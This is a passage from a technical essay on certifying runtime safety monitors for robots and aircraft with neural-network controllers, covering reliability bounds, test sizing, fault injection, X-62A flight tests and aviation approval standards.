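The premise becomes easier to defend if the team defines the types by what limits the monitor rather than by the network's errors. For the braking monitor, these limits include the distance at which a person first comes into view, how fast the robot and the person approach each other, and whether the scanner can detect the person at all. For each type, the engineers then look for the lowest coverage that any network could produce, so only the demand counts would still depend on the network.

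The contract for the warehouse monitor is an extreme case of this. It defines only one type of demand, those that satisfy its assumptions, and guarantees 100 per cent coverage for that type and nothing for any other demand.

### A monitor that may be perfect

A claim of 100 per cent can be wrong, and an assessor has to allow for that. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to do so that doesn't depend on the mix of demands. One of the two had helped to assess the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software had no errors. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that its designers might have claimed it had none.

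Littlewood and Rushby call a system perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. Let pA be the probability that the complex system fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and pB the probability that the simple system is imperfect, which they use instead of its failure rate. If the simple system is perfect, the reactor shuts down. If it isn't, they assume the worst case, in which it fails every time the complex one does. The probability that both fail is then at most pA × pB.

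Multiplying is valid here because whether the simple system is perfect doesn't depend on the particular demand. When the complex system has just failed, the demand was probably difficult, so an ordinary second system is more likely to fail too. But if pB is known, a difficult demand doesn't make the simple system any more likely to contain a flaw.

They then apply the idea to monitors of the kind used in aircraft. In the notation used here,

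accident rate ≤ M + r × p,

where r is the demand rate, p is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of accidents due to parts that the monitor and the controller share, such as a sensor. If the warehouse network creates one demand in 2,000 hours and p is 1 in 10,000, then r × p comes to one accident in 20 million hours. After retraining, the team only has to measure r again. This is what the product rule seemed to offer, and here it is justified, because the formula already treats a flawed monitor as useless and the mix of demands can't make that any worse.

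The figure of one accident in 20 million hours is an average that reflects the assessors' uncertainty about whether the monitor has a flaw, though, and nobody would observe accidents at that rate. If the monitor is perfect, there will be no accidents of this kind, but if it has a flaw, every robot in the fleet could have one every 2,000 hours, because they all have the same monitor. For an owner with a thousand robots, the average includes a 1 in 10,000 chance that the fleet will have an accident every two hours.

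The value of p is a judgement, based on the simplicity of the design, formal proofs and tests without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but they admit that nobody has much experience with such estimates. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the record of earlier, similar systems to support them. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the model to cover a system that is only "quasi-perfect".

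The assessors' doubts about the two systems may also be connected. If the complex system fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which the simple system must also meet. For the two-channel case, Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that a common cause defeats both. With 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB, the total is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. Rechecking the requirements would then help more than a better proof of the simple system.

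A monitor with even one known failure cannot be called perfect. The monitor in the CARLA study missed at least a quarter of the crashes at nearly every level, so its p is 1 and including it in the formula does not lower the estimated risk of failure. Littlewood and Rushby also exclude the monitored condition from the claim of perfection. A laser reading below 2.48 metres is a better sign of danger in some cases than in others, so how well it matches the danger is a question of reliability. A proof can make it almost certain that the warehouse monitor's program is correct, but the share of people the scanner fails to detect must be estimated separately, and for those people the mix of demands matters again.

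### When one part was tuned to the other

The 2-metre threshold from the first warehouse example is too short for a robot at full speed, so the monitor is certainly imperfect and p is 1, even if it never failed with the old network. If the team claimed only that the monitor is perfect for the old network's demands, the claim would depend on the network as well as the monitor, and the next round of training could make it false.

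Much of the evidence about this monitor would still hold after the controller is retrained. The program would still compare the distance with the threshold correctly, the brakes would still act within 0.2 seconds, and the switch would still work. But the team could no longer claim that 2 metres is enough or rely on any of the coverage figures.

Tuning the network to the monitor does less damage than the reverse. Suppose the monitor has a fixed threshold of 2.48 metres and the team trains the network beside it until the network causes few alarms. The remaining demands may be mostly those that the monitor handles badly, so an old coverage figure would no longer be valid. But the bound with p still holds, because it already assumes that a flawed monitor fails on every demand. The team only has to measure the finished network's demand rate with the monitor off.

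Choosing the monitor to suit the controller therefore undermines separate certification, but training the controller to suit the monitor need not. Projects often do both in turn, so the order of the changes in the project log matters. If someone lowered a monitor's threshold after watching the network drive, that threshold is tuned to that network, even if the team later retrained the network alongside the monitor.

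An Airbus A340 incident shows how trying to avoid false alarms can lead to such tuning. In February 2005, two of the aircraft's engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. Littlewood and Rushby recount that two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between the tanks, and the one in charge had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel level and generated a warning. But the warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed, and it didn't count them as failed, so the warning depended on the fuel computers reporting their own failure. The rule was probably meant to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer can judge the fuel level more accurately than the separate device.

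### The case for a controller-independent guarantee

Supporters of runtime assurance can reasonably reply, as Hobbs and colleagues do, that a properly assured mechanism keeps the whole system safe for all time, whichever primary controller it is paired with. If coverage is 100 per cent for every possible demand, every term in the sum over types is zero, so it doesn't matter how retraining shifts demands between types. The theorem on training under a safety filter depends on the same property.

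They could fairly add that the monitor in the CARLA study was never assured in this sense, because nobody had proved that its braking rule was sufficient. Yet it had much of what people recommend for such a monitor, including its own sensor, conventional code, a rule based on braking distance and no tuning to the network. The published results don't separate obstacles it failed to detect from those it braked for too late, so it is hard to say how much a proof would have helped.

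The logic of the reply is sound, but its assumptions need evidence of their own. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) sets out the safety argument for an aircraft with a neural network and a control-barrier filter. Adding the filter simplifies the evidence needed about the controller and the vehicle, but doesn't remove the need for it, and the argument now needs evidence about the filter too. The evidence for the barrier functions alone includes reviewed models of the vehicle, a table of limits on outside disturbances, documented delays, simulations of how accurately the vehicle follows commands, and an analysis of unusual cases. If any of these is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies, and what happens next depends on the network.

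**Model errors.** Suppose the warehouse robot's brakes wear until they slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second instead of 2, and nobody notices. For a robot at 1.5 metres per second, the safe distance is now 3.07 metres, but the monitor still brakes at 2.48. If a person walks towards the robot, it can still be moving at nearly 0.5 metres per second when they collide. With a network that slows to 1 metre per second near people, the safe distance with the worn brakes is only

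1.6 × (0.2 + 0.67) + 0.2 + 0.33 + 0.1 = 2.02 metres,

so the same monitor with the same worn brakes still stops in time. The contract had nothing to do with the network, but once the contract is broken, the careful network is safe and the fast one isn't. An allowance for model errors helps only up to its own size, and it makes the robot stop earlier for everybody.

The monitor's scanner may fail to detect somebody in dark clothing who is bending down behind a low trolley. As long as the network recognises such people in its camera images and slows down, this gap in the monitor does no harm and doesn't show up in accident records. If the network is retrained and recognises them less reliably, the same gap leads to injuries, even though the monitor is as good as before.

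**Gaps in the specification.** In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor that checked the aircraft's data for plausibility treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign that a data connection had failed, and it reset the connection. The stalled aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor did what its designers had required, as Littlewood and Rushby point out, so a proof that it was perfect would not have prevented the failure.

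According to Rowanhill and colleagues, the filter supports the claim that the software doesn't contribute to a hazard only if one of the filter's constraints rules that hazard out. If no constraint rules out shedding the load in a sharp turn, for example, the braking monitor's certificate doesn't cover that hazard, and the evidence has to come from the network itself.

The bound can take failed assumptions into account if M includes all of them and not only the failure of shared parts. Let v be the rate at which an assumption fails while somebody is near the robot, and q the share of these events in which the network would hit that person. Then

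accident rate ≤ r × p + v × q.

Here r includes only the demands within the contract. Suppose that r × p is one accident in 20 million hours, as before, that an assumption fails once in 20,000 hours, and that the network would hit somebody in 1 of 1,000 such events. The second term is also one accident in 20 million hours, so the total just meets the owner's target of one accident in 10 million hours. The team then retrains the network. Its demand rate within the contract falls by half, but it now hits somebody in 1 of 100 cases when an assumption fails. The bound rises to one accident in 1.9 million hours, although anybody who looked only at the demand rate would have approved the change.

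The team can eliminate q by counting every failed assumption as an accident, which sets q to 1. The monitor's certificate would then be independent of the network, but the assumptions would have to fail no more than once in 20 million hours. A site rule against running will not achieve that. A threshold of 3.81 metres, calculated for people who jog, would prevent most violations of the assumption that people don't run, but the robot would stop more often. The owner can therefore make the certificate largely independent of the network by accepting a slower robot.

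Even then, v must not depend on the network. A network that brakes hard all day wears out the brakes sooner, and one that startles people may make them run.

### When separate certificates combine

| Do they combine? | Conditions | What the team still has to measure for each new network |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The monitor's guarantee covers every command the network can issue. Mechanisms outside the network enforce the assumptions, which fail so rarely that every failure could count as an accident. The specification covers the hazard. | The demand rate with the monitor off |
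| Partly | The monitor misses some demands, but the engineers know the lowest coverage for each type, whatever the network does. Or the guarantee covers every command, but its assumptions fail often enough for the network's driving to matter. | The demand rate for each type, and the behaviour of the pair when an assumption fails |
| No | The threshold came from the network's behaviour, the monitor learned from the network's runs, the controller can silence the monitor, or the team knows only an average coverage. | The accident rate of the whole pair |

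Different hazards on the same robot can belong in different rows. The certificates can combine for somebody walking towards the warehouse robot in an open aisle, if the brakes are regularly tested and the threshold is 2.48 metres. They combine only partly for somebody running, because the outcome depends on how fast the network was driving. They don't combine at all for parcels on the wrong shelf, because the only monitor for that hazard is a failure detector calibrated on the network's own deliveries. The monitor's certificate should therefore list the hazards it covers, so that nobody takes the proof about people walking in the aisle as evidence about the other hazards.

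## Testing the monitor alone and the pair together

The certificate for people walking in an open aisle is supposed to hold whichever network drives the warehouse robot, so its tests can't rely on one network to create the dangerous situations. The engineers should first test the monitor on its own, then test the fallback from every state in which the monitor might trigger it, and only then run the robot with the monitor and network together.

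### The monitor without the network

On the test bench, a script takes the network's place and sends any command the engineers choose. Other scripts corrupt the scanner's readings or hold messages back. Engineers call this fault injection. The interface document and the contract already give the correct response to most of these faults, so each test has a clear pass mark:

| Injected fault | Correct response |
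|---|---|
| A commanded speed of 5 m/s, or "not a number" | The input manager rejects it, and a second invalid command in a row triggers the brakes |
| Full speed at every step while a dummy approaches | The brakes act within 0.2 s after the dummy crosses the threshold |
| One missing scan | The robot keeps driving, and the 0.2 s limit still holds |
| Two missing scans in a row | The robot brakes |
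| A scan that arrives after 0.03 s instead of 0.02 s | The monitor treats it as missing |
| A command time-stamped before an intervention | The switch discards it after control returns |
| A monitor program that hangs | The switch loses the monitor's signal, and the robot brakes |

Two mild faults can do harm together, so the engineers should also test combinations. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, do this for a neural network that recognises road signs, degrading its images with effects such as haze and blur. Combining two effects at five strengths each gives 25 test sets. They label each set by the network's accuracy on it. Above 70 per cent the car may drive normally, between 40 and 70 it has to slow down, and below 40 it has to stop driving itself. A second network learns these labels and serves as the monitor.

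The labels describe one particular network. If retraining makes that network better at reading signs in haze, some labels become wrong, so the published process includes building a new monitor after retraining. The bench tests of the laser monitor stay valid because its correct response depends on a distance and a deadline rather than on the network.

Random scenes seldom test the monitor near its threshold. If a script spreads its test distances evenly over 10 metres, only one in 100 falls within 5 centimetres of the 2.48-metre threshold, where a rounding error would matter. The engineers should place many states just inside and just outside the threshold, and vary the robot's speed and when the dummy crosses between two scans.

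Bench tests can show that the program, its timing and the switch work, even for commands that no existing network sends, but they can't show whether 2.48 metres is far enough for a real robot on a real floor or how often the robot will stop unnecessarily.

### The fallback from every state

The monitor may apply the brakes at any permitted speed, with any load, mid-turn or just after handing control back to the learned controller. Five speeds, four loads, three steering angles and two floor surfaces already give 120 combinations. A simulator can run them all, while engineers test the real robot on those that look worst, such as a sharp turn at full speed with the heaviest load. In each test, the robot has to slow down by at least 2 metres per second every second without dropping its load.

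The list must include states that the present network avoids, because the next network might enter them as soon as it is deployed. For example, the list should include sharp turns at full speed even if the present network never makes them.

A fallback may also work only under certain conditions. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter for the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments. Its fallback is a level 180-degree turn, and the design assumes that the aircraft is upright, with a bank angle below 90 degrees. Tests of this fallback would have to include bank angles just below that limit and check what happens if a controller rolls the aircraft past it.

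The tests should run on the robot's own computer with all its other programs active, to reveal delays like those that crashed the SOTER drone. Even a perfect result at this stage does not show whether the monitor will call the fallback early enough.

### The fixed pair

For the last stage, the team freezes the network, the monitor, the threshold and the fallback, and runs them together. Most runs are in simulation, using the paired replay from the driving study, and some are on the warehouse floor with dummies. The team can now measure for the first time how often the network creates demands, how many of them the monitor handles, and how much work is lost to the stops. Chattering may also first appear at this stage, because it depends on how the network behaves after it regains control.

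A team that started by testing the pair together could miss serious faults in the monitor. Suppose the monitor's threshold varies with speed, and its program contains an error that affects only speeds above 1.2 metres per second. The present network never drives faster than 1 metre per second near people, so the pair could run for 10,000 hours and handle every demand without the error having any effect. The next network passes people at 1.5 metres per second and triggers the error in its first week. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that measurements of a monitor are valid only for the model and operating conditions in the test.

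### What to measure

Suppose the robot drives through the same 10,000 simulated one-minute scenes with the monitor off and then on. Turning the monitor on reduces the number of scenes that end in a collision from 200 to 10, but the monitor also stops the robot in 490 of the 9,800 scenes that would have ended without a collision.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of demands in which the monitor prevents the accident | 190 of 200, or 95% |
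| False alarm rate | Share of harmless scenes in which the monitor intervenes | 490 of 9,800, or 5% |
| Warning time | Time between the alarm and the last moment at which the fallback could still prevent the accident | One value per demand |
| Remaining hazard | Accidents that still happen with the monitor on, including any that it causes | 10 in 10,000 scenes |
| Lost availability | Work that the monitor prevents | About 1% of working time, if each unnecessary stop costs 12 seconds |

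The shortest warning times matter more than the average. A robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 1.67 metres of separation from a person walking towards it. If the monitor triggers at 2.48 metres, that leaves 0.31 seconds to spare. This margin falls to zero when the robot is at full speed and all other conditions are at their worst.

The false alarm rate and the lost availability can differ widely. If an operator needed two minutes to restart the robot after each unnecessary stop, the same 5 per cent false alarm rate would take up nearly 10 per cent of the working time.

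Guerin and colleagues define three of these quantities for systems in which accidents differ in severity. Let S be a safety score for everything that follows a decision, and M a score for progress with the task. On average over all situations,

safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without),

residual hazard = S(perfect system) − S(with monitor),

availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with).

The first two add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. If every accident counts the same and the monitor causes none, the safety gain divided by that sum equals the coverage. A monitor that causes more harm than it prevents has a negative safety gain, which a count of detected errors would not show.

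### Why detection accuracy can mislead

Researchers often test a monitor by counting how many of a neural network's errors it flags on a set of images. Guerin and colleagues compared such a count with what happened to a simulated car, which brakes when its neural network detects a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. The monitor also triggers the brakes when an image has too little contrast or when objects appear implausibly between consecutive images. In 53 simulated drives, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the researchers injected image faults such as smoke, glare and missing pixels.

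The monitor performed well on individual images, flagging about three quarters of those in which the network made an error and fewer than a tenth of the others. But about 15 per cent of the drives would have ended in an accident without the monitor, and it prevented only half of these accidents. It also cut the time the car spent driving by 80 per cent, because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

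There were only eight accidents in the 53 drives (15 per cent), so the true coverage could be anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent. The loss of availability is much clearer. The simulation also let the car stop instantly, so a real car would have needed earlier alarms.

In another of their tests, a drone has to make an emergency landing, and the monitor rejects landing zones that look unsafe. The monitor removed 80 per cent of the hazard when scored on individual zones, but about a third when scored on the zone the drone finally chose. Rejecting a good zone can be dangerous, because a drone with no zone left opens its parachute wherever it is.

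Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, survey how researchers evaluate such monitors, and cite a study in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. One common measure they list is the share of bad inputs a monitor catches when it accepts 95 per cent of the good ones. A monitor at that setting can still raise many false alarms. A warehouse network that processes ten images a second processes 1,800 in a three-minute delivery, and rejecting 5 per cent of them would mean 90 false alarms.

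A monitor may also be good at detecting something other than the network's errors. Many detectors flag unfamiliar images, but a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021), three monitors were no more accurate than a random one across 79 datasets.

More recent work, including *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), has adopted the measures of safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. A study can use these names without testing the whole system. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use them for monitors that help an aircraft find the runway in camera images. They score each image separately, so their availability cost is the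 share of good images that the monitors reject. The score would be the same whether the aircraft lost every tenth image, which might still allow a safe landing, or ten in a row at the worst moment.

### How many demands are enough

If a monitor's true coverage is c, it gets through n independent demands without a miss with probability cⁿ. For a coverage of 99 per cent, this probability falls below 5 per cent when

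n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

A team that sees 299 demands and no miss can therefore claim a coverage of at least 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A worse monitor would have passed the test less than one time in 20. The claim becomes more expensive if the team wants more from the same data:

| Claim of at least 99% coverage | Demands needed, without a miss |
|---|---|
| One threshold, fixed beforehand | 299 |
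| The best of 50 thresholds, chosen on the same demands | 688 |
| Five hazard types, with 95% confidence for each | 5 × 299 = 1,495 |
| Five hazard types, with 95% confidence for all five together | 5 × 459 = 2,295 |
| Five hazard types together, and the best of 50 thresholds | 5 × 848 = 4,240 |

The second row is higher because 50 inadequate thresholds have 50 chances to pass by luck. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, the team can allow each threshold only 0.1 per cent, and ln 0.001 / ln 0.99 is 687.3. This correction works however the thresholds are related. If they differ only in distance, and every longer distance prevents all the accidents that a shorter one does, 299 demands are still enough. An inadequate threshold can then pass only if the longest inadequate one passes too, which happens less than one time in 20. The team would have to justify that assumption, since braking earlier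 could leave the robot standing in a forklift lane. It is usually simpler to choose the threshold on one set of demands and test it on 299 fresh ones.

Testing each hazard type separately takes a lot of work but is hard to avoid. In the blind-corner example, the overall average did not show that coverage was only 20 per cent at the corners.

A test that allows no misses also rejects many good monitors. A monitor with a true coverage of 99.9 per cent has a 26 per cent chance of missing at least one of 299 demands. The team could instead plan for 473 demands and allow one miss, which supports the same claim and would pass that monitor 92 per cent of the time. The team has to choose the plan before the test, because adding demands after a miss until the monitor passes would invalidate the confidence level.

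If the network creates one demand every 1,000 hours, collecting 299 demands takes about 299,000 simulated hours. Engineers therefore start most scenes a few seconds before the danger, with the robot already moving towards somebody. This avoids nearly all the driving, but the engineers now decide which demands occur. The tests then measure the monitor's coverage for each type of scene, and the team still needs to know how often the network itself creates each type of demand to calculate an accident rate.

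### Demands that are not independent

The calculation counts independent demands, and test data often contain far fewer of these than they appear to. Dario and colleagues tested their runway monitors on 2,212 synthetic images and on 15 corrupted versions of each, with effects such as fog, blur or noise. The 33,180 corrupted images show only 79 runways. The researchers had used different runways for training and validation because images of the same runway are too similar. If a monitor missed nothing but treated all the images of one runway alike, the data would support a success rate of 96 per cent, compared with 99.99 per cent if all the corrupted images were independent.

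Similarly, suppose 300 demands in a simulated warehouse come from 30 arrangements of shelves, with ten demands in each. If the ten always succeed or fail together, the team effectively has only 30 demands, and 30 without a miss support a coverage of only 90 per cent. The effective number is usually between 30 and 300, but the team can't know where in that range it falls without studying how strongly the results within an arrangement agree.

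Physical tests can also share causes of success or failure. If the same dummy in a bright yellow jacket crosses the robot's path 299 times, the team learns little about people in dark clothing. A single robot has one scanner and one set of brakes, which may be better than average. The team should change the layout, the dummy, the clothing, the floor and, if possible, the robot between demands. Where it can't, it should count each layout or robot once.

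### Searching for demands that the monitor misses

A random sample estimates how often the monitor fails, but it finds rare failures slowly. In search-based testing, a program uses the results so far to choose the next scene. For the warehouse, it could vary the robot's speed, the person's walking speed and direction, the timing of the scans and the position of a shelf. It scores each scene by the smallest gap between robot and person. The program starts with random scenes, fits a statistical model that predicts the gap, and then tries scenes where the predicted gap is near zero or very uncertain.

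The search should also choose the commands, so that the result does not depend on the current network. It then acts as the worst possible network within the command limits.

The contract also helps check the search. The threshold of 2.48 metres has no margin beyond the worst case, so the worst scene within the contract should leave a gap close to zero. If the smallest gap after thousands of scenes is 40 centimetres, the search probably hasn't reached the worst case. If the robot hits the person before it stops, the program, the formula or the simulator contains an error.

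He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, describe such a search at NASA's Ames Research Center. A neural network estimates from the images of a wing-mounted camera how far a taxiing drone is from the runway's centreline, and a simple controller steers. Each run in the flight simulator X-Plane takes about three minutes, so 299 runs would take 15 hours. The search tool, SYSAI, saves runs by concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. It produced several maps of where the system fails:

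- **Starting position.** The tool mapped the starting positions and headings from which the aircraft strays more than 40 feet from the centreline.
- **Time of day.** The developers had trained the network on images from 9 in the morning. It did better around noon, but after 2 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway and the system practically stopped working.
- **Dirt on the lens.** One network did very well overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image. A second network was worse overall but less sensitive to dirt.

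The researchers turned these maps into rules for a monitor. One rule allows the aircraft to use the system only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. Another has the monitor switch from the first network to the second when dirt covers one of the critical areas. An assessor might ask about the half hour after 2 p.m., when the first rule still permits operation but performance has begun to drop.

These rules apply only to this controller, since another network would have different weak spots on the lens. After retraining, the tool can produce new maps, but the old thresholds would no longer be justified. The maps show where the networks fail but don't show which failures the monitor misses. To find those, the team would have to search again with the monitor running for runs in which the aircraft leaves the safe area without an alarm.

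A search can't provide a failure rate, because it deliberately looks for misses. Five misses in 200 scenes therefore don't mean that coverage is 97.5 per cent, and finding no misses doesn't prove that none exist. The team should fix the cause of each miss, keep the scene for testing later versions, and estimate coverage from a separate random sample.

### What simulation leaves out

Most of these demands have to be simulated, because nobody can push a robot towards people thousands of times. A simulator can repeat the same scene with and without the monitor, and it provides the true distance at every moment. But if the simulated robot always brakes at the 2 metres per second squared that the engineers assumed when they set the threshold, no number of runs will show the effect of worn brakes.

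The simulator should therefore use a more detailed model than the monitor does. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), for example, the monitor uses a simple aircraft model, while the final test ran in a more detailed simulation of the X-62A, which engineers had derived from flight data and which includes time delays. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew the simulated aircraft.

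The controller and monitor can also be tested together on a physical stand-in. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) used drones in place of spacecraft to test neural controllers under a monitor that enforced several limits on position and speed. This adds real disturbances and delays, but not the same ones a spacecraft would face in space.

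Some differences from simulation appear only on the real machine. The manager of the military research programme that put learned agents on the X-62A said the first flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations (The Aviationist, *Artificial Intelligence Successfully Piloted The X-62 VISTA*, 2023).

Real operation has the opposite weakness, because the ground truth is missing. If the scanner fails to detect someone and the robot happens to pass at a safe distance, the monitor's log shows nothing unusual. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that operators have to record all the sensor data and label them afterwards, and should repeat this periodically because conditions change.

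### Flight tests on the X-62A

The X-62A comes close to a long trial of one monitor with many controllers. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits and were proven in the late 1990s. When the aircraft approaches a limit, they disconnect the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and hand control to a human safety pilot. According to The Air Current, the Air Force left the safety trips unchanged when it installed learned agents in late 2022. The test pilot school's chief test pilot called the agents "completely unproven robots", yet every flight test with them counted as low risk.

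Edwards Air Force Base reports that the teams made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights in less than a year. At nearly 5,000 lines per flight, hardly any evidence about the agent from one flight applied fully to the next. The trips stayed the same, so evidence about them could accumulate. The teams also increased the danger in steps. The agents first flew defensive manoeuvres against a crewed F-16 and only later attacked nose to nose. In those attacks the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which is little more than a second apart if that was the closing speed.

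This supports assessing the monitor separately. However, a trained pilot was part of the fallback on every flight, so the record is weaker evidence of how the trips would work in an aircraft without one.

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested their safety filter on the same aircraft, much as the bench tests described above would. A human pilot flew instead of a learned agent and deliberately tried to break the limits. The filter blends the pilot's command with the fallback's, and the fallback's share grows from almost nothing to 100 per cent as the aircraft approaches the edge of the recoverable set. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then to dive below 18,700, and the filter kept the aircraft between the two. The researchers report success at all 14 test points over five flights.

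Even if the fourteen successes were independent, they would support a success rate of only 81 per cent, and they covered different limits. "Success" also needs a definition. In the test of g-forces, the pilot pulled hard on the stick, and the filter capped the command at 4 g. The force measured on the aircraft still exceeded the limits by fractions of a g, although the researchers' model rules out such overshoots. They do no harm if the limit leaves some margin, but a safety case would have to state that margin before the flight.

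A human attacker is a good but incomplete substitute for an unknown network. A faulty network can reverse a command ten times a second, which is faster than a pilot can, so scripts should add such commands.

The newest campaigns took place in April 2026. In HAVE HEAT, AI agents used an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A through 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) describes a second programme at the same time, HAVE HOLIDAYS. Tinker Air Force Base (2026) reports that it included tests of safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user. The 27 intercepts show that the agents can do the task, but they don't count as 27 demands on the safety system, because an intercept in which the agent stays well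 inside every limit doesn't test that system.

### Physical tests on ground robots

Test campaigns for ground robots with learned controllers are just as small. Agia's failure detector for the chair-pushing robot, for example, raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 39 per cent, and a rate that high would make the robot useless in a busy warehouse.

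The warehouse team can do somewhat better, because its monitor's task is easier to stage. A motorised rail pulls a dummy across the aisle while a script commands full speed. If each demand takes ten minutes to set up and run, the team can complete 59 in about ten hours. If those demands are independent and the monitor misses none, they support a coverage of 95 per cent. Raising that to 99 per cent would take 50 hours per hazard type, so the team will probably run most of the remaining demands in the simulator.

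The physical runs also check the simulator. Before each run, the team simulates the same scene and records where the robot should stop. If the real robot regularly travels 5 centimetres further, the team has to correct the simulator and repeat the simulated demands, and it may also have to lengthen the threshold.

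## What approval schemes accept and what a change reopens

Industries differ in which test results approvers accept and which approvals remain valid after the controller is retrained. In aviation, robotics and road vehicles, a manufacturer can have some parts assessed on their own, but someone must also assess the finished machine in its intended use. Few of the rules deal directly with a threshold that engineers chose for a particular network.

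### F3269 and easier upgrades

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the aviation standard F3269 requires the monitor, the switch and the fallback to reach the assurance level needed for the controller's function, but allows the controller to remain "unassured".

One aim of this arrangement is to make upgrades cheaper. The 2021 edition allows changes to the controller after the first approval, and ASTM states that this should "minimize subsequent modifications to the certification or approval". This wording does not rule out a review of the new controller, and the main text does not list changes that a manufacturer may make without asking the authority.

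A new controller can also take the aircraft outside the protected operating range. Suppose a drone's old network never flew it above 100 metres, and the engineers tested the fallback only up to that height. If the retrained network flies the drone at 150 metres, the fallback may not work. As with the warehouse ramp, only a limit outside the network can keep every future version within the protected range.

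F3269 requires ("shall") the designer to derive the trigger threshold from the limits of safe operation, so that the fallback can act in time. It also recommends ("should") choosing a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate acceptable. The two can conflict, because the safe threshold depends on the aircraft and its fallback, while the false alarm rate depends on how the controller flies. If a new network causes too many interventions, the team has a reason to loosen the threshold. The requirement takes precedence, but the main text has no rule for a team that considers a shorter trigger distance safe because its network has always slowed down early.

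Another recommendation is not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller. F3269 sets no maximum number of demands, so the team and the authority have to agree on one.

Compliance with F3269 also applies to a complete system. The designer derives requirements from the standard, puts them into the specification of the aircraft or subsystem, and verifies that it meets them. A supplier could reuse most of the evidence about a monitor program in several drones, but each drone's maker would still have to show that the threshold and the fallback suit that drone.

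### Recognition by aviation authorities

An industry standard becomes a dependable route to approval once an authority accepts it as a means of compliance, an agreed way to show that a design meets a rule. *Formulation of means of compliance to SpecialCondition Light UAS*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists the methods and standards the agency recognises for light drones in Europe. The list does not include F3269, but an applicant could still propose it, because EASA has to agree to each applicant's set of methods anyway.

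The European rule closest to separate approval of a monitor covers containment, which means keeping a drone out of neighbouring areas. sUAS News' *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01* (2021) reproduces the rule, which requires the probability of leaving the permitted airspace to be acceptable for the risk involved. No single failure may take the drone beyond the buffer zone around that airspace, and any software whose errors could directly cause this must follow a development standard that EASA accepts.

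Many applicants wanted to meet this rule with a flight termination system, a device that ends the flight before the drone gets too far. EASA therefore wrote a means of compliance based purely on such a device and told a commenter that the method was "tailored and designed" to give credit for it. Manufacturers who choose another approach need a design verification report from EASA, according to sUAS News' *EASA publishes AMC for “enhanced containment” provisions* (2022).

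Much of this evidence would still be valid after a change of autopilot, but the probability of leaving the permitted airspace might not be, because it depends on how the autopilot flies. A retrained network that strayed ten times as often would trigger ten times as many terminations. The neighbouring town might be as safe as before, but more drones would come down inside the permitted area.

EASA's general rule for drone equipment requires that systems, "considered separately and in relation to other systems", be designed so that no single failure can reasonably be expected to end in catastrophe. How closely EASA checks a design depends on which of six risk levels the operation falls into. At level III, manufacturers can declare that they comply, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III* reports that the draft methods for showing compliance place particular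 emphasis on design changes. At level IV, EASA has to verify the design.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts a large set of ASTM standards for small aeroplanes, but FAA (2025) warns that unmanned aeroplanes may fall outside that acceptance and need a method of their own. The agency has since accepted a newer edition, F3264-25, for 65 sections of its rules. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* describes provisions on stalls, structures, lightning and batteries. A drone maker that wants to rely on a runtime monitor should therefore expect to negotiate the method with the authority.

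### Approving the learned part of an aircraft

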